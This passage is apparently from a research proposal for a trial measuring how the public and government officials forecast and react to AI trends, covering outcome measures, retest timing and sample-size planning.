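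Researchers could measure confidence by asking each person for a range they are 80% sure contains the answer. If their confidence is accurate, about 80% of the ranges will contain it. This would show whether a remedy adds to the overconfidence that Cordes and colleagues found.

The trial should measure policy choices separately, because better forecasts may not change them. In three large experiments, Jonas Kaiser found that most people underestimated future increases in inequality, but that these beliefs didn't affect how much redistribution they wanted. The trial should also ask people to forecast the future level of the quantity rather than its growth rate. In a study of more than 3,000 Americans by Haan, Sun and colleagues, forecasts of total stock-market growth over ten years predicted investment choices about twice as well as forecasts of average annual growth, according to the Berlin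 School of Economics.

There is no objectively correct budget for preparing for an AI trend, but researchers can compare two choices made by the same person, as Ambuehl and colleagues did with investments. Participants would divide 100 points between preparing for the trend and other public needs, once after seeing the trend and once after reading a plain statement of what it implies, such as "there is a 70% chance that the level will double within a year". If someone gives preparation 30 points after reading the plain statement, then giving it 55 after seeing the trend is an overreaction of 25 points, and giving it 10 is an underreaction of 20.

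Researchers should repeat the test after three weeks and after eight months, because studies by Foltice and by Clark and colleagues found large losses at those delays. At each retest, participants should answer new series without help, to test practice, and then answer after seeing their group's summary again, to test the two reworded messages. The series should be invented or anonymous, because AI time horizons would grow almost fivefold in eight months at their current pace, and participants might hear about it in the news.

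### How many people, and who

Schonger and Sele's figure of 97 people per group is a reasonable starting point for the sample size. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, such as 40% against 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. The outcome could be whether an answer is within 25% of the correct one. The proposed trial needs more than 97 people per group because it compares three groups with the control and would lose participants over eight months.

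| Requirement | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20-point difference, one comparison | 97 | 388 |
| 20-point difference, three comparisons | 130 | 520 |
| Same, if a third of participants drop out | 195 | 780 |
| 10-point difference, three comparisons, same dropout | 785 | 3,140 |

Researchers can easily recruit 780 adults online, but recruiting that many officials would be harder. The US Congress has only 535 voting members, and few agencies employ hundreds of people who work on AI. Officials are short of time, may not be allowed to accept payment and often change jobs within eight months. Those who volunteer may already be unusually interested in AI or good with numbers. The practice group would take the most time, so it might also lose the most people, which would spoil the comparison.

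Officials in one office also talk to each other, so a message given to one may reach colleagues in other groups. Assigning whole offices to the same group avoids this but requires a larger sample. With ten people per office and a modest correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' answers, each group would need 1.9 times as many people. That would raise the sample from 130 to 247 per group, or 988 across the four groups, before allowing for dropouts.

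A more realistic plan is to run the full trial with the general public and a smaller one with civil servants and legislative staff, who write many of the briefings that officials read. In the smaller trial, each person could see different wordings for different series in random order. Researchers could then compare each person's answers across wordings, which would require fewer participants. Practice would still need a separate group, because people can't unlearn it before the next question, and several governments might have to recruit for that group together.
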